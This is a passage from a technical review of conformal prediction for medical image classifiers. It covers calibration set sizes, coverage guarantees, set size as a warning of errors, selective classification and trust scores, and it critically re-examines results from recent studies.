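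Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose this correction for engineering models and supply software for it. They calculate that when the standard rule is used with 100 cases, about 46% of calibrated models fall below the 90% target and about 10% fall below 86%. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, derives a similar correction for classifiers with two labels.

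Some texts give a simpler formula that needlessly exaggerates the problem. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, quote a bound by Vovk under which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of missed labels is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 calibration cases, a target error rate (α) of 0.10 and a 5% chance (δ) that the guarantee fails, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees coverage of only 78%. The Beta distribution gives about 85% for the same settings, so developers should use it.

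In the table above, 200 calibration cases give a 98.5% chance of at least 85% coverage. Kladny and colleagues consider these guarantees informative only for very large calibration sets, which is too pessimistic for common conditions. Their objection holds for a rare tumour, though, because a hospital may take years to see 200 cases.

### Full conformal prediction

*Full conformal prediction*, the older form of the method, uses every labelled case for both training and calibration instead of splitting them. For each possible label of a new image, it adds the image to the labelled data with that label, retrains the classifier on everything, and scores all the cases. The prediction set includes the label if the new image's score is not among the worst. When the trial label is the true one, the new image has been treated the same way as all the other cases, so the ranking argument from split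 conformal prediction still holds. The method requires retraining the classifier once per label for every patient.

Recent work makes full conformal prediction practical by leaving the large network unchanged and refitting only a simple final layer. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, using nine datasets of tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with 16 labelled images per class. Their sets were up to 27% smaller than split conformal sets built from the same labelled images. However, the split method used the original classifier, while the full method also adapted it to the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better classifier from that of a better procedure. They also tried adapting the classifier and then calibrating it on the same images, but coverage fell below the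 target because the classifier had already been fitted to those images' labels.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, extended the approach to ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A quick conformal step first discards unlikely labels, using up 0.5 percentage points of the permitted error, and the full procedure runs on the rest. Time per image fell from an estimated 500 seconds with ordinary retraining to about 0.03 seconds. They repeated the calibration 50 times on each of 11 datasets, none of them medical, and counted how often coverage was no more than half a percentage point below the target. At an α of 0.10, this happened in 81.8% of runs with their method, 77.6% with full conformal prediction without the discarding step, and 77.1% with split conformal prediction. They attribute their method's advantage to the discarding step, which makes the sets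 slightly too conservative. Their fast refitting is approximate, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

A more fundamental reason why full conformal prediction can't answer Kladny and colleagues by itself is that it reuses the same labelled cases for every patient, so an unlucky collection still affects them all. Bian and Barber proved, for models that predict a number, that no training-conditional guarantee is possible without further assumptions. In the worst case they construct, close to a share α of training sets produce almost no coverage and the rest produce almost complete coverage, so the average is still 90%. Such a training procedure would be unusual, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) derives guarantees for procedures that are suitably stable. But a developer would have to prove that theirs is stable enough, which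 the split method doesn't require.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The standard threshold is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and that rank has to exist. It can be no higher than $n$, which requires $(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n$. Rearranging gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

With fewer calibration cases than the minimum, the guarantee holds only if every set contains every label. For 99.9% coverage, α is 0.001 and the minimum is 999 cases. The stricter guarantee needs more cases, because even a threshold set at the largest of the $n$ scores meets it only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. The last column below lists the smallest such $n$ for a δ of 0.05.

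| Target coverage | Minimum cases, standard rule | Minimum cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

It is better to use more calibration cases than these minimums. With 999 cases, the threshold for 99.9% coverage is the worst score in the calibration set, so one mislabelled photograph could set it for the whole hospital. There is also a 5% chance that the sets will miss the correct diagnosis at least three times as often as intended.

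If developers promise 99.9% coverage for each disease separately, they need at least 999 calibration cases of each. The melanoma data that May and colleagues used has about 55 benign images for every melanoma, so a random sample would need roughly 56,000 images to include 999 melanomas. A single hospital therefore usually can't promise 99.9% coverage for a rare disease.

### Setting the error rate from costs

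An α of 0.10 is a convention, and nothing about medicine recommends it. A lower α means fewer missed diagnoses but longer lists, and each extra label costs time, worry or another test. If $M$ is the cost of a set that misses the true diagnosis, $c$ the cost of one more label and $S(\alpha)$ the average set size, the expected cost per patient is

$$M\alpha + c\,S(\alpha)$$

Developers should keep lowering α for as long as avoiding one more miss takes fewer than $M/c$ extra labels.

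Suppose a clinic's prediction sets average 1.4 labels at an α of 0.10, 1.7 at 0.05 and 2.5 at 0.01. For 1,000 patients, lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 avoids 50 misses and adds 300 labels, or 6 labels per miss avoided. Lowering it further to 0.01 avoids 40 more misses and adds 800 labels, or 20 per miss avoided. The clinic should choose 0.05 if it considers a miss as bad as 10 needless labels, or 0.01 if it considers a miss as bad as 50. Real figures can be of similar size. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu's split conformal sets averaged 2.2 labels at 0.10 and 3.3 at 0.05, or about 22 extra labels for each miss avoided.

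One value of $M$ is rarely enough, because leaving out a nevus does little harm and leaving out a melanoma can kill. Setting a separate α for each dangerous disease makes more sense, but it requires calibrating on each disease's own cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have melanoma. Cutting the error rate for melanoma from 0.10 to 0.02 would avoid 4 missed melanomas. If it also put melanoma on 200 more lists, the clinic would have to decide whether finding one more melanoma is worth 50 further examinations. Doctors and patients can debate that question more easily than a value of α. To calibrate at an error rate of 0.02, the clinic would also need at least 49 melanoma cases.

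Lowering α too far would give even obvious images long lists, as raising the threshold would have done for image A.

The error rate also does not determine what kind of misses occur. Zwart shows that for two-label classifiers, the chosen rates fix how many cases of each class the sets miss, but the data determine whether those misses are empty sets, which can prompt a second look, or wrong one-label sets, which give no warning. He therefore recommends choosing the threshold first and then counting wrong one-label sets on a separate labelled audit set. If there were none in 300 audit cases, developers could be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors was below 1%. This holds only if they chose the threshold beforehand. Developers who try several error rates on the audit set and keep the best-looking one need fresh cases to check it.

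### Splitting by patient

All the sample sizes above count independent cases, and images from the same patient are not independent. Ten photographs of one mole share the same skin, lighting and camera, and thousands of patches from one tissue slide share the same stain and tumour. Developers should therefore assign all of a patient's images, slides and visits to only one of the training, calibration and test sets.

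If a patient's images are in both the training and calibration sets, the network may recognise features it has already learned from that patient. Its calibration scores are then better than they would be for a new patient, so the threshold is too low and coverage in use falls below the target. If a patient's images are in both the calibration and test sets, measured coverage can look adequate despite this shortfall, because the test images resemble the calibration images more closely than a new patient's would.

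Even with a clean split, many images from few patients make a calibration set look larger than it is. Survey statisticians use an approximation for grouped data, in which $m$ images per patient with correlation $\rho$ reduce $n$ images to an effective number of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 patches from 20 slides, 50 from each, and a correlation of 0.3 between patches from the same slide, the effective number of calibration cases is about 64. This raises the standard deviation of coverage from about 1 percentage point to nearly 4. The simplest fix is to calibrate on one randomly chosen image per patient, so that $n$ is the number of patients. A hospital that wants its sets to include the correct label for all of a patient's images at once can use each patient's worst score instead.

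Kladny and colleagues describe dividing their tissue images between training, calibration and testing, but don't mention keeping each patient's images together. Shuffling images at random makes the calibration and test images exchangeable, so the study's close match with the Beta distribution was expected and is little evidence of coverage for new patients. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues found that even ordinary split conformal sets missed their target on some medical datasets, including one for grading prostate cancer. They attribute this partly to testing on patients who were absent from calibration, and partly to chance and to different mixes of diseases in the calibration and test data.

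## Testing whether larger sets go with more errors

Average set sizes, such as those Fayyad and colleagues reported, can hide many wrong answers that came with short lists. Developers can find them by sorting labelled test cases by set size and counting the errors at each size. The test cases must be new ones that played no part in training, tuning or calibration. For each set size, the developers need:

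- the number of cases
- coverage
- top-label error, the share of cases whose most probable label is wrong

If set size is a useful warning, the classifier's top label should be wrong more often when the set is larger. Coverage should stay near the target at every size, because a clinician who gets three diagnoses needs the right one to be among them. Measuring error and coverage requires a reference diagnosis, which experts may dispute. On cervical smears, Hagos and colleagues found that the sets matched the experts' labels exactly for only about a third of the image tiles.

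### A test on abdominal CT images

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) examined coverage by set size on OrganAMNIST, a public collection of 58,850 small abdominal CT images in 11 organ classes. Their classifier's top prediction was correct for 93.2% of the 17,778 test images. They set α to 0.10 and built RAPS sets, choosing the penalty on large sets that gave the smallest average set size.

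Only 10 of the 17,778 sets contained more than one label, and 4 of those 10 left out the true one. About 1,200 of the one-label sets contained the wrong label, and their size did not distinguish them from the correct one-label sets.

The sets could meet their 90% target without a second label because the classifier's first choice was already right more than 90% of the time. The same can happen whenever a classifier's accuracy exceeds its target coverage. Developers who want set size to vary should choose an α below the classifier's error rate.

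Octadion and colleagues repaired the sets by choosing the penalty λ differently. They sorted the sets for a batch of tuning images into groups by size, such as two or three labels, or four to six. Then they picked the penalty whose worst group came closest to the target coverage:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda} \; \max_m \; \big|\text{Cov}(G_m, \lambda) - (1-\alpha)\big|$$

where $\text{Cov}(G_m, \lambda)$ is the coverage in size group $G_m$. The table shows the sets before and after the change. The top-label errors follow from the published accuracy, coverage and set counts.

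| How they chose the penalty | Labels in set | Images | Coverage | Top-label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average set | 1 | 17,768 | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Smallest average set | 2 or more | 10 | 60% | at least 40% |
| Even coverage by size | 1 | 16,534 | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Even coverage by size | 2 or more | 1,244 | 94.5% | about 41% |

After the repair, the classifier's first choice was wrong about ten times as often in the larger sets as in the one-label sets. This is good evidence that set size can help flag likely errors. Coverage was also fairly even, at 94.3% for sets of two or three labels and 97.7% for the 88 longer ones. The average set size rose only from 1.00 to 1.09 labels.

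The repair is simpler than its formula suggests, because whenever Octadion and colleagues varied the method's settings as a check, the search chose a penalty of zero, which turns RAPS back into APS. Overall coverage also rose from 93.2% to 95.7%, so part of the improvement comes from requiring higher coverage. A fairer comparison would keep the original penalty and lower α until coverage reached 95.7%, but they don't report one.

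The 60% coverage in the second row is calculated from 10 images, and a 95% confidence interval for it is about 26% to 88%. When a size group is this small, developers should merge it with neighbouring groups or report the raw counts.

The results were similar on PathMNIST, a collection of colon tissue images in nine classes. Of the 7,180 test images, 8 had sets with more than one label under the original penalty, and 634 did after the repair. Coverage after the repair was at least 88% in every size group.

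The LAC sets in the same experiments are a reason for caution, because their coverage was 80.5% on the CT images and 73.0% on the tissue images, against a target of 90%. Chance can't explain gaps this large with thousands of validation images. The calibration images were probably easier than the test images, or the code contained an error. Octadion and colleagues also claim that their method ensures a 90% chance that the set includes the correct label for every patient, which is wrong. They concede elsewhere that no method can guarantee coverage at each set size without further assumptions.

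### How well set size ranks errors

A single number can summarise how well set size separates wrong answers from right ones. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a larger set than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. With $S$ for set size,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{wrong}} > S_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{wrong}} = S_{\text{right}})$$

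An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer had a larger set than every right one. At 0.5, set size is no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

On the repaired CT sets, about 43% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones came with two or more labels. This gives an AUROC of about (1 + 0.43 − 0.04)/2, or 0.69. Using the exact number of labels, instead of just whether there was more than one, could change it by at most 0.01. Most of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1 comes from ties, since more than half of the wrong answers and nearly all the right ones had one-label sets.

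A radiologist who reviewed the 1,244 images with larger sets would look at 7% of all images and see 43% of the errors. Reviewing a random 7% would find 7% of the errors. But the radiologist could also review the 1,244 images with the lowest top probability, which requires no conformal prediction. Developers should always compare the share of errors in these two groups, with the same number of images in each. Octadion and colleagues do not report this comparison.

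Plain confidence probably predicts errors at least as well as set size, because the sets come from the same probabilities and calibration adds only one threshold, which is the same for every image. With two labels and LAC, set size adds no information to confidence. If a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set, the set has two labels when the top probability is 0.80 or less and one label otherwise. A doctor who sees only the size can tell whether the top probability was above 0.80, but can't tell 0.81 from 0.99.

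With three or more labels, set size can add information beyond the top probability. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 give a set of two labels, while 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 give a set of three at the same threshold. Experiments are needed to show whether this information helps predict errors.

Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, ran the comparison on everyday photographs. They ranked images by several measures of doubt, removed the most doubtful first, and averaged the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images as the share removed rose from 0% to 90%. A better ranking removes errors earlier and so gives a higher average. They built the prediction sets with LAC and added the leading label to any empty set.

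| Photographs | Top probability | Set size, α = 0.10 | Conformal confidence | Set size over all error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.7% | 91.4% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.3% | 84.3% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 86.9% | 87.1% | 86.2% | 88.1% |

Set size at an α of 0.10 was worse than top probability at ranking errors on three of the four datasets. On ImageNetV2 it was better by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of either figure. Lowering α to 0.01 made set size much better at ranking errors on Caltech-101 (96.0%) and much worse on ImageNetV2 (82.9%).

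The same researchers tested whether set size could identify images from outside a classifier's training data, using a classifier for ten kinds of everyday object. At an α of 0.10, set size had an AUROC of exactly 50% on all four benchmarks they tabulate, as it would if every image got a set of the same size. Using the top probability instead gave AUROCs between 60% and 94%.

### A continuous measure

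*Conformal confidence*, in the fourth column of the table, doesn't require choosing a single error rate. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the coverage at which an image's set grows from one label to two. Its classifier sorted galaxies into three classes, so set size gave only three levels of doubt, a problem that many medical classifiers share.

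In the clinic with 19 calibration photographs, image B has probabilities of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. Its set is {nevus} at 85% coverage and has more than one label at any higher target, so its conformal confidence is 85%. For image A, the ordinary mole, the set keeps its single label up to 95% coverage, the highest level that 19 cases allow. Image C, the melanoma that the classifier labels a nevus with 0.97 probability, also gets 95%. A continuous measure can separate A from B more finely than set size does, but it still doesn't identify C as a likely error.

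Walls and colleagues also point out that conformal confidence depends only on the score of the second-ranked label, so it ignores how far ahead the leading label is. Under LAC, an image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.00 would get the same value as one with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Chau and colleagues show that with LAC, ranking by conformal confidence is the same as ranking by the second-highest probability, apart from ties. This ranking did worse than ranking by top probability on three of their four datasets.

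The last column shows their best overall results, which came from averaging the logarithm of set size over all error rates. This average matched or beat top probability on three datasets. But with APS or RAPS scores instead of LAC, top probability ranked errors better than all five of the measures they built from the full range of sets, in all seven combinations of dataset and model. None of the data were medical, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison on its own images.

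A related proposal, *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), fixes the set size and lets the error rate vary. In one example with two labels and a classifier that is right 97.7% of the time, ordinary sets at a fixed error rate had one label for 196 test cases and two labels for 4. The proposed method always returns at most one label, together with an estimated error level for that case. For a doctor who needs a single answer, that estimate could be more useful than knowing that almost every set has one label, although it still comes from the classifier's scores.

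### The objection to trusting one-label sets

Besides treating large sets as a warning, some researchers keep the classifier's answer only when the set has one label, in the hope of higher accuracy. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, call this an incorrect use of the method. The publications they criticise include a 2022 study of prostate biopsies by Henrik Olsson and others.

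They tested APS sets on two kinds of medical image. HAM10K contains photographs of seven skin conditions, and their networks classified 77.8% of them correctly. CAMELYON17 contains tissue slides from five clinics. They cut these into small patches with or without tumour, and the networks classified 97.6% of the patches correctly. They trained five networks on each dataset and calibrated each network ten times, using 500 random images for the skin data and 1,000 for the tissue data.

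Overall coverage on the skin photographs was almost exactly on target, but it varied a good deal with set size. One-label sets contained the true diagnosis more often than the target required, so larger sets must have contained it less often on average. Coverage also varied by disease, and was above target for nevi but below target for all six other conditions, including melanoma.

Mehrtens and colleagues had trained on patches from three of the five clinics in the tissue data. Coverage fell below target on patches from the other two clinics, and also on patches from the original three when they changed the proportions of tumour and normal tissue. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. They warn that recalibrating at every site could be a heavy burden, and that a hospital with enough labelled data to do so might do better to improve the classifier.

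Mehrtens and colleagues object to relying on one-label sets for two reasons. First, the coverage guarantee does not determine how many one-label sets there will be or how accurate they will be. Second, one-label sets were more accurate than the rest, but the researchers attribute this to the network's confidence, which would have been just as good a guide without the conformal step. The comparisons by Chau and colleagues mostly support the second reason.

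The problem is worse for tasks with few labels. With two labels, a set can only be empty, contain one label or contain both, and a doctor cannot tell from a set with both which one is right. Mehrtens and colleagues showed that seven labels may not be much better. Treatment often depends on whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant, so they merged the seven skin conditions into these two categories. Most sets then contained both, and the share of one-category sets fell as the target coverage rose. A set such as {nevus, melanoma} is still a reason for the doctor to look further, but if most patients get one, it is little help in deciding which patients to see first.

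### A limit on one-label errors

Mehrtens and colleagues write that conformal prediction gives no guarantee at all for one-label sets. This goes slightly too far. All misses together make up at most a share α of cases on average, and they are of three kinds:

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{one label, wrong}) + P(\text{several labels, all wrong})$$

The middle term therefore can't exceed α. Dividing by the share of one-label sets gives a limit on their error:

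$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one label}) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{one label})}$$

At an α of 0.10, if 90% of sets have one label, at most 11% of those labels are wrong. If only 10% of sets have one label, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

These figures match two scenarios that Mehrtens and colleagues describe for a classifier with two labels and 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of cases get a correct single label, 10% get a wrong single label and 10% get both labels, so 10/90, or 11%, of one-label sets are wrong. In the second, 90% of cases get both labels and 10% get a wrong single label, so every one-label set is wrong. Both scenarios reach the limit exactly.

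With two labels, the only misses are empty sets and wrong one-label sets. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove that the error among one-label sets is then

$$\frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one label})}$$

The proof is for an idealised version of the method that learns each true label before the next prediction and breaks ties at random. Hospitals can still use the formula as an estimate without knowing any diagnoses, because they only have to count the sets. Suppose that 1,000 patients get 40 empty sets, 800 one-label sets and 160 two-label sets at an α of 0.10. The estimated one-label error is (100 − 40)/800, or 7.5%. A hospital can repeat this for several values of α and plot the estimated error against the share of patients who don't get a one-label set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that some combinations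 of the two can't be achieved. On one chemical dataset, a simple classifier never gave one-label sets for more than about 40% of cases.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the true miss rate. If an unlucky calibration set raised that rate to 13%, the one-label error in the example would be 11.3%, although the counts could look much the same. For split conformal prediction, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues therefore correct the formula with a second parameter, similar to the δ in training-conditional guarantees.

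Even when the limit holds, it can be too loose to be useful. The tissue classifier that Mehrtens and colleagues trained was wrong for 2.4% of images before any selection for confidence, so a limit of 11% adds no information. Their skin classifier was wrong for 22% of images, so the limit at an α of 0.10 becomes informative once more than about 45% of sets have one label.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a scoring rule that balances small average set size against a high share of one-label sets. A higher share lowers the limit on one-label error, but the actual error can still rise. On the CT images, the repair reduced the share of one-label sets from 99.9% to 93.0%. This raised the limit from 10.0% to 10.8%, but the actual error fell from 6.8% to 4.2%.

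### Selective classification

For developers who want reliable single answers, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend *selective classification*, in which the classifier answers only when its top probability reaches a threshold τ. The requirement is

$$P\big(Y = \hat{y}(X) \;\big|\; \max_k p_k(X) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\hat{y}(X)$ is the most probable label. Here α is the permitted error among the answers that the classifier gives, not among all patients. As before, the developers also choose δ, the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

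To find the threshold, they start with a very strict one, count how many calibration cases it accepts and how many of those are wrong, and compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the limit exceeds α. For example, if a threshold accepts 200 cases and 6 are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is just under 6%. With ten times as many cases and the same error rate, the limit would be about 3.7%.

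If a threshold is too strict, too few cases pass it to show that the error rate is low. Even if 30 cases pass and all are classified correctly, the upper limit on the error rate is still 9.5%. Mehrtens and colleagues saw this effect on both of their datasets, where the accuracy they could guarantee first rose and then fell as the classifier declined more images. For the tissue patches, declining more than 40% of cases helped only with far more calibration images. They could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

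With two labels, LAC and selective classification can accept the same images, because LAC also gives a one-label set only when the top probability is above some threshold. They differ in how developers choose the threshold. Conformal calibration bases it on the share of all patients whose set misses the true label, while selective classification bases it on the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is what a doctor acting on those answers needs to know.

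Selective classification shares some weaknesses with prediction sets. Its guarantee is an average, so it can hold even when most of the accepted melanomas are misclassified, and it fails when patients differ from the calibration cases. It also gives no answer for images it declines, whereas a prediction set would at least narrow the possibilities. Developers can combine the two methods, giving single answers above the threshold and sets below it, provided they test the combination as a whole.

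### How many wrong answers the set rescues

The *rescue rate* is the share of wrong first choices for which the set still contains the true diagnosis. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, measured it on breast and lung cancer data that included tissue slides and gene activity, and averaged the results over several models at an α of 0.10. The breast tasks were to classify a genetic change called loss of heterozygosity and to identify the tumour's subtype. The lung tasks were to identify the biopsy site and the tumour site.

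| Task | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | One-label sets | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, loss of heterozygosity | 59.6% | 90.2% | 1.99 | 23.6% | 75.7% |
| Breast, subtype | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.00 | 31.0% | 72.6% |
| Lung, biopsy site | 45.6% | 93.1% | 2.55 | 1.4% | 87.3% |
| Lung, tumour site | 44.4% | 91.5% | 2.51 | 3.3% | 84.8% |

Hu and colleagues call the sets a meaningful safety net. But the rescue rate is highest where the classifier is worst, and simple arithmetic explains why. If the sets always include the classifier's first choice, every miss is also a wrong first choice, and

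$$\text{rescue rate} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{coverage}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

All four rates in the table fit this formula to within about 0.1 percentage points. At 90% coverage, a classifier that is right half the time has a rescue rate of 80%, and one that is right 90% of the time has a rescue rate of zero. The rescue rate therefore gives no information beyond accuracy and coverage. On the CT images, it was about 37% for the repaired sets and almost zero for the original sets.

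Developers can judge a rescue rate by comparing it with chance. The first task had three labels, and the sets averaged about one label beyond the first choice. Adding one of the other two labels at random would rescue about half of the wrong answers, so 75.7% is a real gain over chance, but a smaller one than it first appears. The subtype task had four labels, so adding one at random would rescue about a third.

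Small prediction sets were too rare in these tasks to help a doctor much. For loss of heterozygosity, the upper limit on the error rate for one-label sets is 0.10/0.236, or 42%, which is higher than the classifier's overall error rate of 40%. For the two lung tasks, the limit is above 100%.

### Confident errors and trust scores

On the CT images, about 690 of the 1,209 wrong answers, or 57%, still had one-label sets after the repair. These count as failures in the rescue rate because their sets contain no other label.

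Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, looked for a pattern in such misses. They sorted everyday photographs by the classifier's top probability and by the rank it gave the true label. When the classifier's first choice was wrong, coverage fell as its confidence rose. This pattern remained even though they had applied temperature scaling to all their classifiers.

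Their remedy adds evidence from outside the probabilities. A *trust score* compares a new image with the training images, after removing the most unusual ones from each class:

$$\text{Trust}(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest image of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest image of the predicted class}}$$

Suppose the distance from image C to the nearest training image of a nevus is 5, and to the nearest melanoma is 2. The trust score is 2/5, or 0.4, which suggests that "nevus" may be wrong even though its probability is 0.97. The method fits a threshold that varies with both confidence and trust score, so images like this one can get longer lists.

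Kaur and colleagues grouped test images by confidence and by the rank of the true label, then measured how far coverage was from 90% in each group. On ImageNet, the average gap fell from 33 percentage points to 24, but the average set grew from 4.3 labels to 22.4. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the gap fell from 26 points to 22 and the average set grew from 14.2 labels to 16.0.

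Kaur and colleagues also tried the method on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. The average set grew from 27.3 labels to 30.2. The lowest coverage for any skin type rose from 86% to 87%, and the average gap between diseases fell from 7.7 points to 7.5. These are small gains for three more labels on an already long list. For these photographs, they report coverage by skin type and disease but not for confident errors, so the benefit for a case like image C is unproven.

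The method also depends on the trust score being a good proxy for the true label's rank, as Kaur and colleagues acknowledge. A melanoma that closely resembles the moles in the training data would have mostly moles as neighbours, so its trust score would also be high and the set could remain {nevus}.

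## Telling an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one

A doctor can often diagnose an ambiguous case with a biopsy or a second opinion, and a prediction set helps by listing the possible diagnoses. An unfamiliar image is harder to handle safely because the right diagnosis may not be among the classifier's labels.

Set size often misses unfamiliarity because of how a network computes its probabilities. It first reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, and then calculates the raw scores from them. With only two labels, nevus and melanoma, the probabilities depend on a single number, the difference $d$ between the two raw scores:

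$$p_{\text{nevus}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

On the boundary between the labels, $d$ is zero and both probabilities are 0.50. If the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20, it contains both labels whenever $d$ lies between −1.39 and 1.39. Photographs with some features of each diagnosis tend to fall in this range and get two labels.

Suppose someone submits a photograph of a tattoo. The network computes $d$ for it as for any other image. If the dark ink pushes $d$ to 6, nevus gets a probability of 0.998 and the set is {nevus}. The formula doesn't measure whether the training data contained anything like a tattoo. The set would widen only if the tattoo fell near the boundary.

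*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault called *feature collapse*, in which a network computes nearly the same features for very different images. Even a method that compares an image's features with those of the training images could then fail to distinguish the tattoo from an ordinary mole.

### Ambiguity in cervical smears

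Hagos and colleagues tested prediction sets against both kinds of doubt, using 301 cervical smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. Software selected up to 24 small image tiles from each smear, and six experts with at least 16 years of experience labelled them. The team then trained three networks to sort the tiles into four classes: normal, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefacts. The calibration set had 1,441 tiles. The test set had 438 tiles from 25 other slides, and the same four experts labelled every tile in it.

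The experts often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.32. They would probably have disagreed more on an unfiltered set of tiles, because the researchers dropped tiles on which no two experts agreed, and the software was more likely to select tiles with high confidence scores.

The table gives the results at an α of 0.05. Coverage is the share of tiles whose set contained the experts' majority label. "Size match" is the reported share of tiles whose set had as many labels as the experts gave between them. "Exact match" is the share whose set matched the experts' list exactly.

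| Rule | Network | Coverage | Average size | Size match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | ResNet-50 | 89% | 1.60 | 75.3% | 34% |
| LAC | ResNet-18 | 92% | 1.69 | 85.2% | 34% |
| LAC | EfficientNet-B0 | 93% | 1.85 | 83.1% | 32% |
| APS | ResNet-50 | 94% | 2.08 | 84.9% | 29% |
| APS | ResNet-18 | 96% | 2.08 | 92.9% | 29% |
| APS | EfficientNet-B0 | 96% | 2.27 | 75.8% | 26% |
| RAPS | ResNet-50 | 97% | 2.29 | 70.3% | 22% |
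| RAPS | ResNet-18 | 98% | 2.21 | 79.9% | 27% |
| RAPS | EfficientNet-B0 | 97% | 2.47 | 57.5% | 18% |

LAC tended to leave out labels that at least one expert had given, while RAPS tended to add labels that none had. Hagos and colleagues warn that a doctor who finds the right diagnosis in a set may assume that the other labels in it are plausible too.

The size match looks much better than the exact match, and they conclude from it that most of the methods captured ambiguity well. But the highest figure, 92.9%, can't be what its description says it is. The same paper reports average precision (the share of a set's labels that some expert had given), average recall (the share of the experts' labels that the set contained) and average F1, which combines the two:

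$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When a prediction set and the experts' list have the same length, precision and recall are equal, so F1 equals their plain average. Any gap between F1 and that average must come from tiles where the two lengths differ. With four labels and four experts, the gap on one tile is largest, at 0.225, when one list has a single label and the other has all four.

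For APS with ResNet-18, average precision was 0.72, recall 0.76 and F1 0.69. The mean of precision and recall therefore exceeded F1 by 0.05, or by at least 0.04 allowing for rounding. This gap can be at most 0.225 for a single tile, so at least 0.04/0.225, or about 18%, of the tiles must have had sets of the wrong length, and the true size match was at most about 82%. The same calculation rules out three more of the nine figures, those for APS with ResNet-50 and for LAC with ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

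One possible explanation is that the researchers compared totals, such as the number of two-label sets and the number of tiles with two expert labels. These totals can match even when the counts for individual tiles differ, as when one tile has a one-label set and two expert labels, and another has a two-label set and one expert label.

A broader study by two of the same researchers, *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Hagos and Lundström, 2025), also points to a weaker link. It tested eight networks on four datasets with between five and fifty annotators per item. The correlation between the sets and the human labels was very weak to weak in the vast majority of cases and moderate in a few. Walls and colleagues cite this result and add that nobody has yet formalised the connection between set size and ambiguity. The simulation in which sets grew steadily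 near class boundaries is therefore a poor guide to how sets behave on real images.

### Why LAC missed its target

LAC with ResNet-50 reached only 89% coverage in the cervical study, against a target of 95%. LAC also fell short with the other two networks and at every other error rate. At an α of 0.20, its coverage was between 68% and 71% instead of 80%. Hagos and colleagues do not explain these shortfalls.

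The 6-point gap in coverage could be due to chance, because the 438 test tiles came from only 25 slides. If tiles from the same slide have a correlation of 0.3, the 438 tiles carry about as much information as 74 independent ones, and the standard deviation of measured coverage is at least 2.5 percentage points. A 6-point gap would then be unusual but possible. If the tiles were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 points, and chance would be an implausible explanation.

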